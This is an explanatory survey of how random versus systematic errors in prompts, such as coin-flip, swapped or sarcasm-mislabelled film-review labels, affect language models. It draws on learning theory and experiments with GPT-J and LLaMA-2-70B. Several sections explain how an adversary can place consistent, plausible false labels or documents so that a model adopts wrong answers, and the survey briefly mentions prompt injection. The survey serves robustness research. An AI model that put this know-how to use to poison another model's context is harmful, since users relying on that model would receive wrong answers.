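# Random versus systematic corruption in tests of whether language models follow misleading context

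## What misleading context is and two ways to simulate it

Misleading context is text that accompanies a question to a language model and supports a wrong answer. Researchers study its effects by putting errors in the prompt, the text given to the model, and measuring how the answers change. Many of these tests place the errors at random, whereas the mistakes of real people and the falsehoods of adversaries tend to be believable and consistent with one another.

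### Memory and context

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a very large body of text, and it retains much of what that text contains. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, call this parametric memory because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. In practice, parametric memory is whatever the model can answer without help from the prompt. The model's context is everything it receives when it answers: instructions, examples, documents, earlier turns of the conversation and the user's latest message.

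When the context conflicts with a model's memory, the model should usually follow the context. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of the men's football World Cup. Argentina held the title from 2022 until the 2026 final, so a model trained in between will name them as champions. A sentence in the prompt reporting that Spain beat them corrects this, provided the model follows it over its memory. Models should also rely on context for information in a firm's internal documents, which no public model has seen in training. But people can also plant false information in text that a model will read (prompt injection), and following the context then does harm. A false statement can look exactly like a correction. Always preferring one source would not work either, because some tasks call for context, some for memory and some for both (*Task Matters*, 2025).

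A false statement can override only an answer that the model would otherwise have given. Fouilhé and colleagues found that small models almost never gave the real author of a book when the prompt named a false one. Several of those models could not name the author without the false statement either, so there was no memory to override. Careful tests therefore ask the question without misleading material first. Xie and colleagues do this and discard every question for which the model says it does not know the answer.

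Misleading content can appear in four main places. The first is a demonstration, a worked example in the prompt that pairs an input with its label or answer. The second is a document, such as a web page that a search tool returns. The third is a user's claim, such as that a review is favourable when it is not. Errors in a user's own material work in much the same way. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the example of an inexperienced programmer whose insecure code makes a model more likely to continue with insecure code. The fourth is a reasoning step, a line in a partly finished solution on which later lines depend.

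### Eight film reviews, corrupted three ways

Suppose someone wants a model to sort film reviews into positive and negative. The prompt contains eight labelled reviews, followed by a ninth without a label. Four of the labelled reviews are positive and four are negative, and two of the negative ones are sarcastic. One of the eight, a line about air conditioning, comes from Mishra, Kanojia and colleagues (2017), in *Harnessing Cognitive Features for Sarcasm Detection*; the other seven are fictional.

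| Review | Correct label | (a) Coin-flip labels | (b) Swapped labels | (c) Sarcasm mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving from start to finish. | positive | negative (wrong) | negative (wrong) | positive |
| The best cast of the year. | positive | positive | negative (wrong) | positive |
| I walked home smiling. | positive | positive | negative (wrong) | positive |
| Sharp, funny and short. | positive | negative (wrong) | negative (wrong) | positive |
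| Dull and badly lit. | negative | positive (wrong) | positive (wrong) | negative |
| The plot makes no sense. | negative | negative | positive (wrong) | negative |
| The kind of movie you see because the theater has air conditioning. | negative | negative | positive (wrong) | positive (wrong) |
| A triumph, if you enjoy watching cement set. | negative | positive (wrong) | positive (wrong) | positive (wrong) |

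The coin-flip labels are an example of random corruption, in which errors are independent of one another and of the content. All eight labels came from coin flips, but only four are wrong because the coin landed on the correct label for the other four. The error rate, meaning the share of items in the context that are wrong, can therefore be lower than the share that were randomised. It also varies between draws. Eight tosses give exactly four errors only about 27% of the time, and occasionally give one or seven.

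The swapped labels and the mislabelled sarcasm are both systematic corruption, meaning errors that follow a pattern or agree with one another. Swapping gives an error rate of 100%. Mislabelling the sarcastic reviews gives only 25%, but both errors are in the same direction, and a reader could state the rule behind them, which is to label every review by its literal meaning.

Research on errors in training labels has a notation for these distinctions. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) write T<sub>ij</sub>(x) for the probability that an item x whose true label is i ends up with label j. For the coin flips, T<sub>ij</sub>(x) is 1/2 for every pair of labels and every review. For the swap, it is 1 whenever i and j differ. For the sarcasm errors, the probability that a negative review is labeled positive is 1 if the review is sarcastic and 0 if it is not,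 so it depends on the review itself as well as its true label. Wei and colleagues paid workers to label small photographs and found that human errors depend on the item in this way. Workers also tended to mix up things that look alike, confusing trucks with automobiles far more often than with anything else.

### Who would make which errors

Fatigue may cause systematic errors, although annotation theory largely treats it as a source of random ones. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, classes fatigue and lapses of attention as random error. But a tired annotator who labels a whole stretch of film reviews "negative" makes errors that all point one way. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three native speakers of Setswana labelled 3,565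 tweets. Agreement between them fell from 92 in the first batch to 60 in the seventh, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. Over the same period, two of the three gave longer runs of the same label. The increase was slight, from about 1.5 labels per run to 1.9 at most, so it is only suggestive.

The disagreements also clustered. Pairs of annotators split between negative and neutral 1,448 times, but between positive and neutral only 420 times, which Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute to indirect and ironic phrasing. So a tired annotator probably produces a mixture of random errors and mislabelled sarcasm, though the share of mislabelled sarcasm is hard to estimate. When Mishra and colleagues asked seven graduate students whether short texts were positive or negative, individual accuracy was about the same on sarcastic texts (72% to 91%) as on the rest (75% to 91%). By contrast,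 *A Multimodal Corpus for Emotion Recognition in Sarcasm* (2022) reports that a recheck of an existing set of emotion labels found most of the errors in sarcastic utterances.

Sarcasm is only one feature of a text that can cause labeling errors. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (Chong, Hong and Manning, 2022) reprints a review from IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews. The review praises the production and the soundtrack and then calls the content "pretty horrible", yet it is labeled positive in the collection.

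Swapped labels would most naturally come from a confused user. If someone believes that 1 means negative when it means positive, that one misunderstanding makes every label wrong. A user who misses irony would instead make the sarcasm errors.

Dawson and Polikar (2021), in *Rethinking Noisy Label Models*, assume that a malicious labeller works out the most likely label and then submits the second most likely, because that is the wrong label most easily confused with the right one. With only two labels, the second most likely is always the other one, so their rule swaps every label except where the adversary has misread the review. A complete swap is easy to notice, so an adversary who expects someone to glance over the examples would do better to mislabel only the sarcastic reviews, where a wrong label might go unnoticed. An adversary who wants the model to work badly, and does not care which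 wrong answers it gives, could choose labels by coin flip.

### Four properties that tests change together

The errors in the swapped prompt follow a consistent rule, but there are also twice as many of them as in the coin-flip prompt. If a model does worse on the swapped prompt, either difference could be the reason. With only two labels, these differences can't be separated when every label is wrong, because the result is always a swap. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, increased the proportion of flipped labels step by step. On their two-label tasks, flipping 50% amounts to random labels and flipping 100% to a full swap, so the number of errors and their consistency rise together. A third label, such as "neutral", would separate them, because all eight labels could then be wrong with or without a consistent rule.

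The obvious remedy is to hold the number of errors fixed. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), which deals with training labels for error detectors, sets the share of wrong labels at 15% in every version of its data. One version flips labels at random. Others follow a method of Chong and colleagues and replace the final label with one from a human annotator who disagreed with it. The versions then have the same share of errors, but labels that a person chose are likely to be more plausible than random ones, as well as more systematic.

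A plausible error is a wrong answer that a competent reader or model might believe, and it need not be systematic. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) gives an example from a set of science questions. The supporting text explains that cells form tissues and tissues form organs, and the correct label, "cells", is replaced with "tissues". Errors like this could be scattered through a prompt with no rule connecting them. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) plants an error in just one of four demonstrations, for instance a sum worked with the wrong operator. The paper calls this systematic corruption because the experimenters control the error's position, but a single error cannot form a pattern with others. Errors can also be systematic without being plausible, as when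 a consistent label swap marks "Dull and badly lit" as positive, which nobody would believe.

Studies that use false documents have mostly varied plausibility and the method of making the documents together. The older method replaces a name in a true passage with a random name of the same type. In an example from Xie and colleagues, this produces a passage in which London is the capital of the United States and contains the Washington Monument. Their own method has a model write a new, coherent passage around the false answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares the headline figures for the two methods. Models kept to their memory in 47% of cases under name replacement, and followed the context in 96% of cases when the false passages were fluent. Those figures come from separate studies of different models, so they alone cannot show how much the quality of the false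 passage matters. Xie and colleagues did test both methods on the same models, and those models also followed the coherent passages more often.

Misleading contexts also differ in who asserts the error. "This review is positive" can appear in the prompt as a label, a sentence in a newspaper article or the user's own opinion. A researcher who compares random labels with a user who insists on a wrong answer has changed both the source of the error and its structure.

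### Loss of accuracy and adoption rate

There are two basic ways to score a model when its context is corrupted. Loss of accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly with a correct context minus the share it answers correctly with a corrupted one. The adoption rate is how often it gives the specific wrong answer that the corrupted context supports. Studies of false documents often report the memorisation ratio, which is roughly the opposite of the adoption rate. It is the number of answers from memory divided by the number from either memory or context.

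With swapped labels and only two classes, every wrong answer is also the answer that the context supports. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, eight IMDB film reviews as demonstrations. Accuracy on new reviews was 93.7% with correct labels and 48.4% with swapped ones, so the other 51.6% of answers in the swapped condition matched the swap. Random guessing would match it about as often. Jerry Wei and colleagues point out that accuracy has to fall well below 50% before one can say that a model has adopted the swap rather than guessed.

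Using more than two classes makes it easier to distinguish confusion from adoption of the wrong labels. Krishna Kumar ran the same model on news stories with four possible topics, using demonstrations that consistently gave each topic another topic's label. Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 43.9%, nearly as large a loss as on the film reviews, but only 20.8% of answers matched the labels the demonstrations supported. If the errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong topics, each would have received 18.7% of answers, so the loss looks like mostly confusion and very little adoption. Models can also adopt the wrong labels. When Halawi and colleagues gave an older model, GPT-J, up to 40 demonstrations with consistently wrong labels, the rate at which it chose the supported wrong label, relative to chance, doubled.

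The sarcasm errors show the opposite danger, that a small drop in accuracy can hide a high adoption rate. Suppose a model correctly labels 100 new reviews, ten of them sarcastic, when its demonstrations are correct. If it fully absorbs the rule from the mislabelled prompt, it gets only the ten sarcastic reviews wrong. Its accuracy drops by just ten points, but its adoption rate on the sarcastic reviews is 100%. Coin-flip labels might well reduce the same model's accuracy more, but they don't support any particular wrong answer that it could adopt.

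Random corruption is easy to produce, and the experimenter can set the amount precisely. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) still uses it, deleting words, replacing them with random common ones or garbling their spelling, at rates from 10% to 100%. Models have often done well on such tests. In the best-known case, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found that random labels lowered most of their twelve models' scores by no more than five points. But independent errors can cancel one another out, unlike errors that agree. Does a model that withstands random corruption also withstand systematic corruption when the errors are equally many, equally plausible and from the same source?

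## Why independent errors cancel and shared errors do not

Suppose a reader puts a yes-or-no question to fifteen sources and believes the majority. Each source is wrong 30% of the time. If the sources err independently, the majority is wrong only when eight or more err on the same question, which happens about 5% of the time. If all fifteen copy one original, they are right or wrong together, and the majority is wrong 30% of the time. On average, 4.5 of the fifteen sources are wrong in either case, so the reader cannot tell the two cases apart from the error rate alone.

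Some arrangements of errors are worse than copying. Eight wrong sources are enough to decide the vote, so further errors on that question do not change the result. Someone who could place the errors would do the most damage by putting exactly eight on some questions and none on the rest. With the same 30% average, the majority would then be wrong on 56% of questions.

### Effective sample size

Most real sources are neither independent nor copies. The usual measure of how far they err together is the pairwise correlation r, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for sources that always err together. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026), a paper on combining several answers from a model, shows how to turn r into an equivalent number of independent sources. Score each source 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let p be the probability that it is wrong. Each score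 has variance p(1 − p), and each pair of scores has covariance r × p(1 − p). To get the variance of the share of sources that are wrong, add up the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances and divide by n²:

p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With m independent sources the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective sample size:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Fifteen sources with a correlation of r = 0.2 are worth 15/3.8, or about four independent ones. Adding more barely helps, since a hundred are worth only 4.8. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) points out that the number cannot exceed 1/r, which here is five.

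The effective sample size describes how much the share of wrong sources varies, but it does not determine how often the majority is wrong, because the same correlation can arise in different ways. In the model in *The Phases of Hierarchy*, sources all copy one answer with probability r and otherwise answer independently. At r = 0.2, the majority is wrong 10% of the time (0.2 × 30% plus 0.8 × 5%). *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals from language models, uses a model in which the chance of error varies, as it would if some questions were harder for every source. When this model is applied to the fifteen sources with the same correlation, the majority is wrong 20% of the time.

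| How the errors of fifteen sources fall (each wrong 30% of the time) | Pairwise correlation | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0 | 5% |
| All copy one answer on a fifth of questions | 0.2 | 10% |
| Some questions are harder for every source | 0.2 | 20% |
| Exactly eight are wrong, or none | 0.29 | 56% |
| All copy one answer every time | 1 | 30% |

Language models' own errors are strongly correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families and found that their votes were worth two independent ones. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models' votes were worth about 1.6 independent ones. The three model calls in *Unanimously Bullish* had a correlation of 0.96, so they were worth 1.03 independent votes. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with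 the 64.9% expected from independent calls. None of these studies put errors into a prompt, but several passages written by language models may well amount to fewer independent sources than they appear to when they are used in one.

Voting works when errors differ. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, a synthesis of other people's results, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) cite a gain of 17.9 percentage points on school mathematics problems from sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer. They argue that voting corrects reasoning errors, which vary from one sample to the next, but helps little when the model lacks a fact, because every sample then fails in the same way.

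### How much a label reveals

When the errors are in demonstrations, agreement between them does more than swing a vote. It gives the model something to learn. Mutual information measures this in bits, where one bit is enough to decide between two equally likely answers. If C is the true class of a film review and L is its label, the mutual information is the sum, over every combination of class and label, of

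P(C, L) × log₂ [P(C, L) / (P(C) × P(L))]

When two classes are equally common and labels are assigned by coin flip, each of the four combinations of class and label has probability 1/4. This equals the product of the separate probabilities, so every logarithm is log₂ 1 = 0 and the labels carry 0 bits about the class. When the labels are always swapped, only two combinations occur, each with probability 1/2. This is twice the product, so each logarithm is log₂ 2 = 1 and the labels carry 1 bit, the same as correct labels. Consistently wrong labels in the context therefore specify a rule as precisely as correct ones do, while random labels specify none.

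More errors can therefore mean more information. On a two-class task, labels that are independently wrong 30% of the time carry about 0.12 bits each, and so do labels that are wrong 70% of the time. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) explains that an error rate of one half destroys all information about the target, while above one half the labels are informative about its opposite. Random labels on a two-class task are wrong half the time on average, so they carry the least information.

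The figure of 0 bits holds for the process that makes the labels, but a short run of coin flips can still look like a rule. With eight film reviews, six or more of the labels will be wrong 14% of the time. The calculation also uses only the class of each review, so it understates how much a model can learn from the mislabelled sarcastic reviews, whose labels depend on tone as well as class.

### Random noise and malicious noise

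Learning theorists study how much corruption a learner can tolerate. In the standard set-up, the learner sees labelled examples and must, with high probability, find a rule whose error on new, correctly labelled items is below some limit ε. Angluin and Laird studied random classification noise, in which each label is flipped independently with probability η. They proved that a learner can recover the correct rule at any η below one half by choosing the one that disagrees with the fewest labels.

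The reason is that random noise leaves the ranking of rules intact. A rule with true error R disagrees with a noisy label in two situations: the rule is wrong and the label is right, or the rule is right and the label is wrong. Adding their probabilities gives

(1 − η)R + η(1 − R) = η + R(1 − 2η)

At η = 0.3, a perfect rule disagrees with 30% of the labels and a rule with 10% error disagrees with 34%. The perfect rule's lead has shrunk from ten percentage points to four, so the learner needs more examples to detect it. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) proves a version of this result in which the sufficient number of examples grows with 1/(1 − 2η)². At η = 0.3, about 13,200 examples are enough to pick a rule with at most 10% error from 1,000 candidates with 95% confidence. Fewer might be enough, but eight demonstrations are far below that number.

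Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied a much harsher case. Errors still occur at random, but an adversary who knows the true rule and the learner's state can make each one any item with any label. No learner can guarantee an error below ε if the corruption rate is ε/(1 + ε) or more. For 90% accuracy, the limit is a corruption rate of about 9%.

Their proof can be illustrated with film reviews. Suppose one review in ten is sarcastic praise, and the learner must decide whether to label reviews by their intended meaning or by their literal wording. The two rules agree on plain reviews. The adversary controls one example in eleven and always submits a sarcastic review labelled "positive". If intended meaning is the correct rule, every eleven examples contain, on average, nine plain reviews, one honest sarcastic review labelled "negative" and one example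 from the adversary. If literal wording were correct, an adversary could produce the same mixture by submitting sarcastic reviews labelled "negative". The learner therefore cannot tell which rule is correct, however many examples it sees. It does best by guessing at random on sarcastic reviews, which makes it wrong on 5% of all reviews, half the 10% it would risk by committing to one rule. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) proves that learners allowed to answer at random can get close to this halved error in general, without an enormous sample.

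This adversary is dangerous because it can choose where the errors go. Diochnos gives a result for a weaker adversary that receives a random share of the labels and decides only whether to flip each one. The number of examples that suffices against random noise also suffices against this weaker adversary. If it receives a random 30% of the labels, it can mislabel only about 30% of the sarcastic reviews, so the correct labels still outnumber the false ones.

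An adversary who can choose which labels to falsify needs far fewer false labels. Diochnos gives an example in which flipping slightly more than ε/2 of all labels raises the learner's error to ε. For 10% error, that means falsifying just over half the labels on a tenth of the items, or a little over 5% of the total. The adversary falsifies only a bare majority, as when exactly eight of fifteen sources are wrong. This is enough because the learner in the example can adopt a separate answer for each group of items, so its answer for a group depends on the error rate within that group. In the prompt with mislabelled sarcasm, that rate is 100% for the sarcastic group. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) also treats independent label noise as one of the more trivial cases for training, and concentrates on errors that the learner can imitate.

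### Average case and worst case

Suppose there are 100 ways to corrupt a prompt and five of them flip the model's answer. A tester who picks corruptions at random will report a failure rate of 5%. An adversary who knows which five work, or can try them all, will always succeed. More random testing helps only if the tester looks at the worst result. A tester who tries 45 different corruptions has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five, but the average failure rate over the 45 would still be about 5%.

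An average of 5% can also reflect very different risks. If every question has five dangerous corruptions out of 100, an adversary who chooses the corruption can flip every answer. If five questions in 100 fail under every corruption and the other 95 under none, the average is again 5%, but an adversary can flip only those five answers. A tester has to record the results for each question to tell these cases apart.

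The worst case can occur without an adversary. There are 28 ways to mislabel exactly two of the eight film reviews. If a model fails only when the two sarcastic reviews are mislabelled, a test that places two errors at random will find the failure one time in 28, but a person who takes irony literally will cause it every time. The random test therefore predicts the failure rate correctly for random errors but greatly underestimates it for that person's errors.

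### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

The learners in these theorems have no information about the task beyond a list of candidate rules, so random labels on a two-class task would reduce them to chance accuracy. The models that Min and colleagues tested lost little accuracy with random labels, so they must have had knowledge of the task before seeing the examples. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) offers an account of how models use such knowledge.

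Documents hang together. A short biography, for example, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. Xie, Liang and colleagues call whatever gives a document this coherence its concept, and argue that a model must infer the concept in order to predict the next word well. Given a prompt with demonstrations, the model does the same thing and asks, in effect, what kind of document this is. Its answer is an average over concepts:

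P(answer | prompt) = sum over concepts of P(answer | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

By Bayes' rule, the weight on a concept is proportional to its prior probability (how common it was in training) times the probability of the prompt under that concept. Each demonstration that fits one concept better than another shifts weight toward the better fit, and over many demonstrations the weight on the worse concept shrinks exponentially. The proof holds only if the evidence inside each demonstration outweighs the confusion caused by stringing unrelated examples together. In accompanying experiments, small networks trained on artificial text built from five concepts became more accurate as demonstrations grew in number and length, but they failed when the prompts came from concepts absent from training.

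A post from the Stanford AI Lab applies the account to random labels. Choosing labels by coin flip removes the link between review and label, but the reviews, the set of possible labels and the layout still point to sentiment classification, so a model that knows this task can identify it from them. The post explains Min and colleagues' results after the fact, so their agreement with the account is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

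Consistently wrong labels should have a different effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model assigns a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 to the sentiment labels being swapped, and assumes that 10% of labels are errors whether or not the labels are swapped. Each label that is wrong by the ordinary meaning then multiplies the odds of a swap by nine, and each correct label divides them by nine. Four correct and four wrong labels cancel exactly, leaving the probability of a swap at 1 in 1,000. Four wrong labels with no correct ones raise it to 87%, and eight raise it above 99.99%.

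Only the two mislabelled sarcastic reviews provide evidence of literal reading, since literal and careful readers agree on the other six. Together they multiply the odds of literal reading by 81, which raises a prior of 1 in 1,000 to 7.5% and a prior of 1 in 10 to 90%. Plausibility therefore sets the prior, and consistency determines whether the evidence adds up or cancels.

This depends on which concepts the model has available. If they include labelling reviews by coin flip, then four correct and four wrong labels raise the odds of coin-flip labelling over ordinary labelling about sixtyfold. A model that inferred coin-flip labelling would give the correct and wrong labels equal probability. So the account predicts that random labels do little harm only if documents with coin-flip labels were rare in training.

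It is also unclear how well the account explains rules that no training document followed. The Stanford post describes a test in which GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, learned almost perfectly an invented task of matching sports to animals and vegetables to sports. The post suggests that models may combine familiar operations, such as permuting a set of labels. If so, a consistent swap would be easy to learn even if the model had never seen one.

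### Models need not count votes

The order in which people vote does not affect the result, but when Xie, Liang and colleagues rearranged the same four demonstrations, the accuracy of their small networks varied by 10–40%. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites further evidence that language models violate a condition Bayesian learning must satisfy when order carries no information.

Models can also respond abruptly when a count changes by one. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, eight demonstrations labelled "cat" or "dog", followed by a description of a dog. With seven "cat" labels the model was right 42% of the time, and with eight it was never right. A majority vote would give "cat" in both cases. A Bayesian learner could show this jump, because a single "dog" label rules out the concept "always answer cat". However, Liu also reports a response to nonsense labels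 that is hard to reconcile with the Bayesian account.

The calculations are therefore best treated as predictions to test. The adoption rate should rise as demonstrations with consistent errors are added, but not when the same number of scattered errors is added. A plausible rule should need fewer demonstrations than an implausible one. For documents, the calculations don't predict what a model will do with fifteen copies of the same false article. It might treat them as one source, as a careful reader would, or simply count them as fifteen.

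## Experiments with worked examples in the prompt

Labels are the easiest part of a prompt to corrupt cleanly, because an experimenter can change the label on a demonstration without changing anything else. Min and colleagues did this with six models, the largest of them GPT-3, on 26 datasets, 16 for classification and ten for multiple choice. They ran each model with two methods, for a total of twelve set-ups. In the direct method, the model predicts a text's label. In the channel method, the experimenter supplies each possible label in turn and picks the one that makes the text most probable. Prompts normally contained 16 demonstrations.

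Random labels lowered scores by no more than five points in most set-ups, with average losses of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Other changes did more damage. Replacing the demonstration texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups tested, and using random English words as labels lowered the direct method's scores by 5 to 16 points. Min and colleagues concluded that the models used demonstrations mainly to identify the kind of text and the kind of answer in the task, and had already learned the link between the two in training.

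Some features of the design kept the losses small. Several of the direct set-ups were hardly better than guessing on many datasets even with correct labels, so random labels could not lower their scores much. Many of the random labels were also correct, as in the coin-flip prompt. The averages do include some large losses, such as nearly 14 points for GPT-J on sentences from financial news.

Min and colleagues also tested prompts with every label wrong on nine of the datasets. MetaICL, a small model with extra training on prompts containing demonstrations, kept 92% of the benefit of demonstrations in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J kept 97% of the benefit in multiple choice, but its classification score fell by nearly 10 points.

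The difference between GPT-J's two results may come from the structure of the errors. In multiple choice, each question has its own options, so the wrong answers cannot easily form a rule. If the answer in a demonstration is that feet create valleys, nothing follows about the next question. In classification, the same few labels recur, so wrong labels can form a rule. Min and colleagues drew each wrong label at random from the other classes, but three of their five classification datasets have only two classes, so every label was swapped for the other. The tasks also differ in other ways. Even a correct answer about valleys is little help with the next question, and GPT-J used the channel method for classification and the direct method for multiple choice.

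### Permuted, random and half-correct labels

Halawi and colleagues compared consistent and random errors on the same model and tasks. They gave GPT-J 40 demonstrations from each of 14 classification datasets. In one condition, they permuted the labels, so each class always received another class's label. In a second, they drew the labels at random. In a third, they left half of the labels correct and permuted the rest. Their measure of accuracy corrects for any overall bias towards one label.

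| Labels | Share wrong | Accuracy lost | Loss if every error did equal harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted | 100% | 28 points | 28 points |
| Random | about 63% | 15 points | 18 points |
| Half correct | 50% | 12 points | 14 points |

Permuted labels did nearly twice as much harm as random ones, but the number of errors, rather than their consistency, could explain most of the difference. Permuted labels contained about 1.6 times as many errors. A random label is wrong half the time with two classes, two-thirds of the time with three, and more often with more classes, which averages about 63% over the 14 datasets. If every wrong label did the same harm, random labels would have lowered scores by 18 points, and they actually lowered them by 15.

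The calculation assumes that each error does equal harm. Learning theory suggests that scattered errors should do little harm until they approach half of the labels. If so, the calculation attributes too much of the harm to the number of errors. Kim and colleagues (2022) relied on a similar assumption in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*. As Min and colleagues point out, they estimated the effect of random labels by interpolating from results with negated labels. This method cannot show whether the structure of the errors matters, because it treats a random prompt as a partly negated one.

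The random and half-correct conditions have the most similar error rates, and the half-correct labels, whose errors are more orderly, did slightly less harm. With two classes the conditions hardly differ, because random labels are also correct about half the time. With more classes, half-correct labels still narrow each item down to two candidates, the true class and its regular replacement, while random labels don't. Consistent errors can therefore preserve some useful information even when they also mislead.

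GPT-J was also unusually sensitive to permuted labels, which lowered its score by 28 points, compared with 12 for the smaller GPT2-XL and 16 for the larger GPT-NeoX. The same model was the exception in Min and colleagues' experiment, so its results are a poor guide to models in general.

### Where the wrong answer arises

To find out whether GPT-J was confused or had adopted the wrong labels, Halawi and colleagues calculated a "permuted score", which is the share of questions on which the model picks the label that the permutation supports, divided by the share expected from random guessing. On a four-class task, a score of 1 means the model picks that label 25% of the time, and a score of 2 means it does so 50% of the time. This score doubled over 40 demonstrations, so at least some of the lost accuracy came from the model adopting the wrong labels.

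Halawi and colleagues then looked for where in the model the wrong answer appears. GPT-J processes text in 28 layers. A technique called the logit lens turns the model's internal state after any layer into a prediction, as if processing had stopped there. In the early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and permuted labels. On all but two datasets, the results then separated sharply between layers 13 and 14, a point they call a critical layer. When they cut out everything after layer 16, accuracy with permuted labels rose from 37% to 48%, while accuracy with correct labels fell only from 66% to 64%.

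Much of the damage came from attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to the current one. Halawi and colleagues used a toy task to identify five heads that focused on the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the question. Switching off these heads, about 1% of the total, closed 39% of the gap between correct and permuted prompts on average, and 15% when only half the labels were permuted.

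Attention heads that copy labels from similar examples would produce this pattern. When the labels are permuted, similar examples all supply the same wrong label, so the copies reinforce one another, whereas they conflict when half the labels are correct. But the effect varied widely between datasets, and stopping early also improved accuracy with random labels, so the mechanism does not respond only to consistent errors.

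The early layers seem to preserve the ordinary meaning of the label words. When Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in a film-review task, stopping the model at an early layer no longer gave better-than-chance accuracy after wrong demonstrations. The letters have no usual link to praise or criticism, so the early layers had no ordinary meaning to use.

### Wrong labels with and without a rule

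An experiment needs at least three classes to separate the effect of structure from that of error rate, because only then can every label be wrong with or without a fixed rule. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) come close to this design in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*. They tested seven models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Three are transformers, the standard architecture, which can access every earlier word directly. Two are state-space models, which compress earlier text into a running summary, and two combine both architectures.

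The first experiment varied the share of correct labels and used 4 to 32 demonstrations. When no more than a quarter of the labels were correct, adding demonstrations made the models less accurate. When three-quarters were correct, adding them helped all the models except Mamba2 and Zamba2. Random and half-correct labels gave similar results.

In the second experiment, the researchers flipped the labels by a fixed one-to-one rule, for example writing "non-hate" wherever "hate" was correct. They counted an answer as right if it followed the flipped labels. By this measure, all seven models did better with demonstrations than without.

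With only two classes, a prompt whose example labels are all wrong is the same as one whose labels are all flipped, so the two experiments differ only in scoring. An answer that follows the flipped labels counts as an error in the first experiment, which therefore seems to show harm, and as a success in the second, which seems to show learning.

A gain in the second experiment does not prove that a model has learned the flip, either. On a two-class task, a model that gets 70% of answers right without demonstrations scores 30% against flipped labels. If wrong demonstrations then reduce the model to guessing, its score rises to 50%, even though it has not learned the flip. Results for datasets with three or more classes would be more informative, but Wang and colleagues mainly report averages over all their classification datasets.

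Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, tested larger models with many more demonstrations. They filled each prompt to capacity, which was 140 film reviews or 45 news stories for LLaMA-2-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. After 140 reviews with swapped labels, the model followed the swap only 2 points less often than it followed correct labels.

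LLaMA-2-70B was much worse at learning rules with more classes. When Kossen and colleagues gave each of four news topics another topic's label, the model followed the rule 51 points less often than it followed correct labels. With three classes of financial news, the difference was 13 points. Krishna Kumar's smaller model also mostly failed to adopt such a rule for four news topics. These rules may be harder because the model has to learn four separate replacements from about 11 examples each.

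Kossen and colleagues tried telling the models about the swap, for example with an instruction that negative meant positive and positive meant negative. These instructions sometimes helped when there were few demonstrations, but the advantage disappeared as more were added.

### The same errors in a different order

Kossen and colleagues also ran an experiment that held the number of errors constant. Half the demonstrations had ordinary labels and half had swapped labels, which came first, came last or alternated with the ordinary ones. A learner that weighed every demonstration equally would give the same answers in all three cases.

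For almost every combination of model and task, the answers differed across the three prompts, and the models leaned towards whichever labelling came last. The errors in all three prompts were equally many, equally plausible and from the same source, so this is unusually direct evidence that the arrangement of errors matters. A tired annotator's errors may bunch towards the end of a batch. If a prompt keeps the examples in their original order, those errors could do more harm than the same number scattered throughout.

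None of these experiments covers errors that depend on the content of the item, such as mislabelled sarcasm, because their rules relabel whole classes.

### How much randomisation models tolerate

Kossen and colleagues found much larger losses from random labels than Min and colleagues had. LLaMA-2-70B's accuracy fell on all nine of their tasks, by 3.6 to 34.8 points and by 22 on average. They suggest that Min and colleagues saw smaller effects partly because they used only 16 demonstrations and mostly smaller models.

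Accuracy can also hide a loss of confidence, because a model that becomes less sure of the right answer may still choose it. On film reviews, random labels cost Falcon-7B-Instruct, a smaller open model, only 3.6 points of accuracy, but they lowered the typical probability it gave the correct label by about 12%. For LLaMA-2-70B the fall was about 40%. (These percentages convert the average change in log likelihood, the measure that Kossen and colleagues report.)

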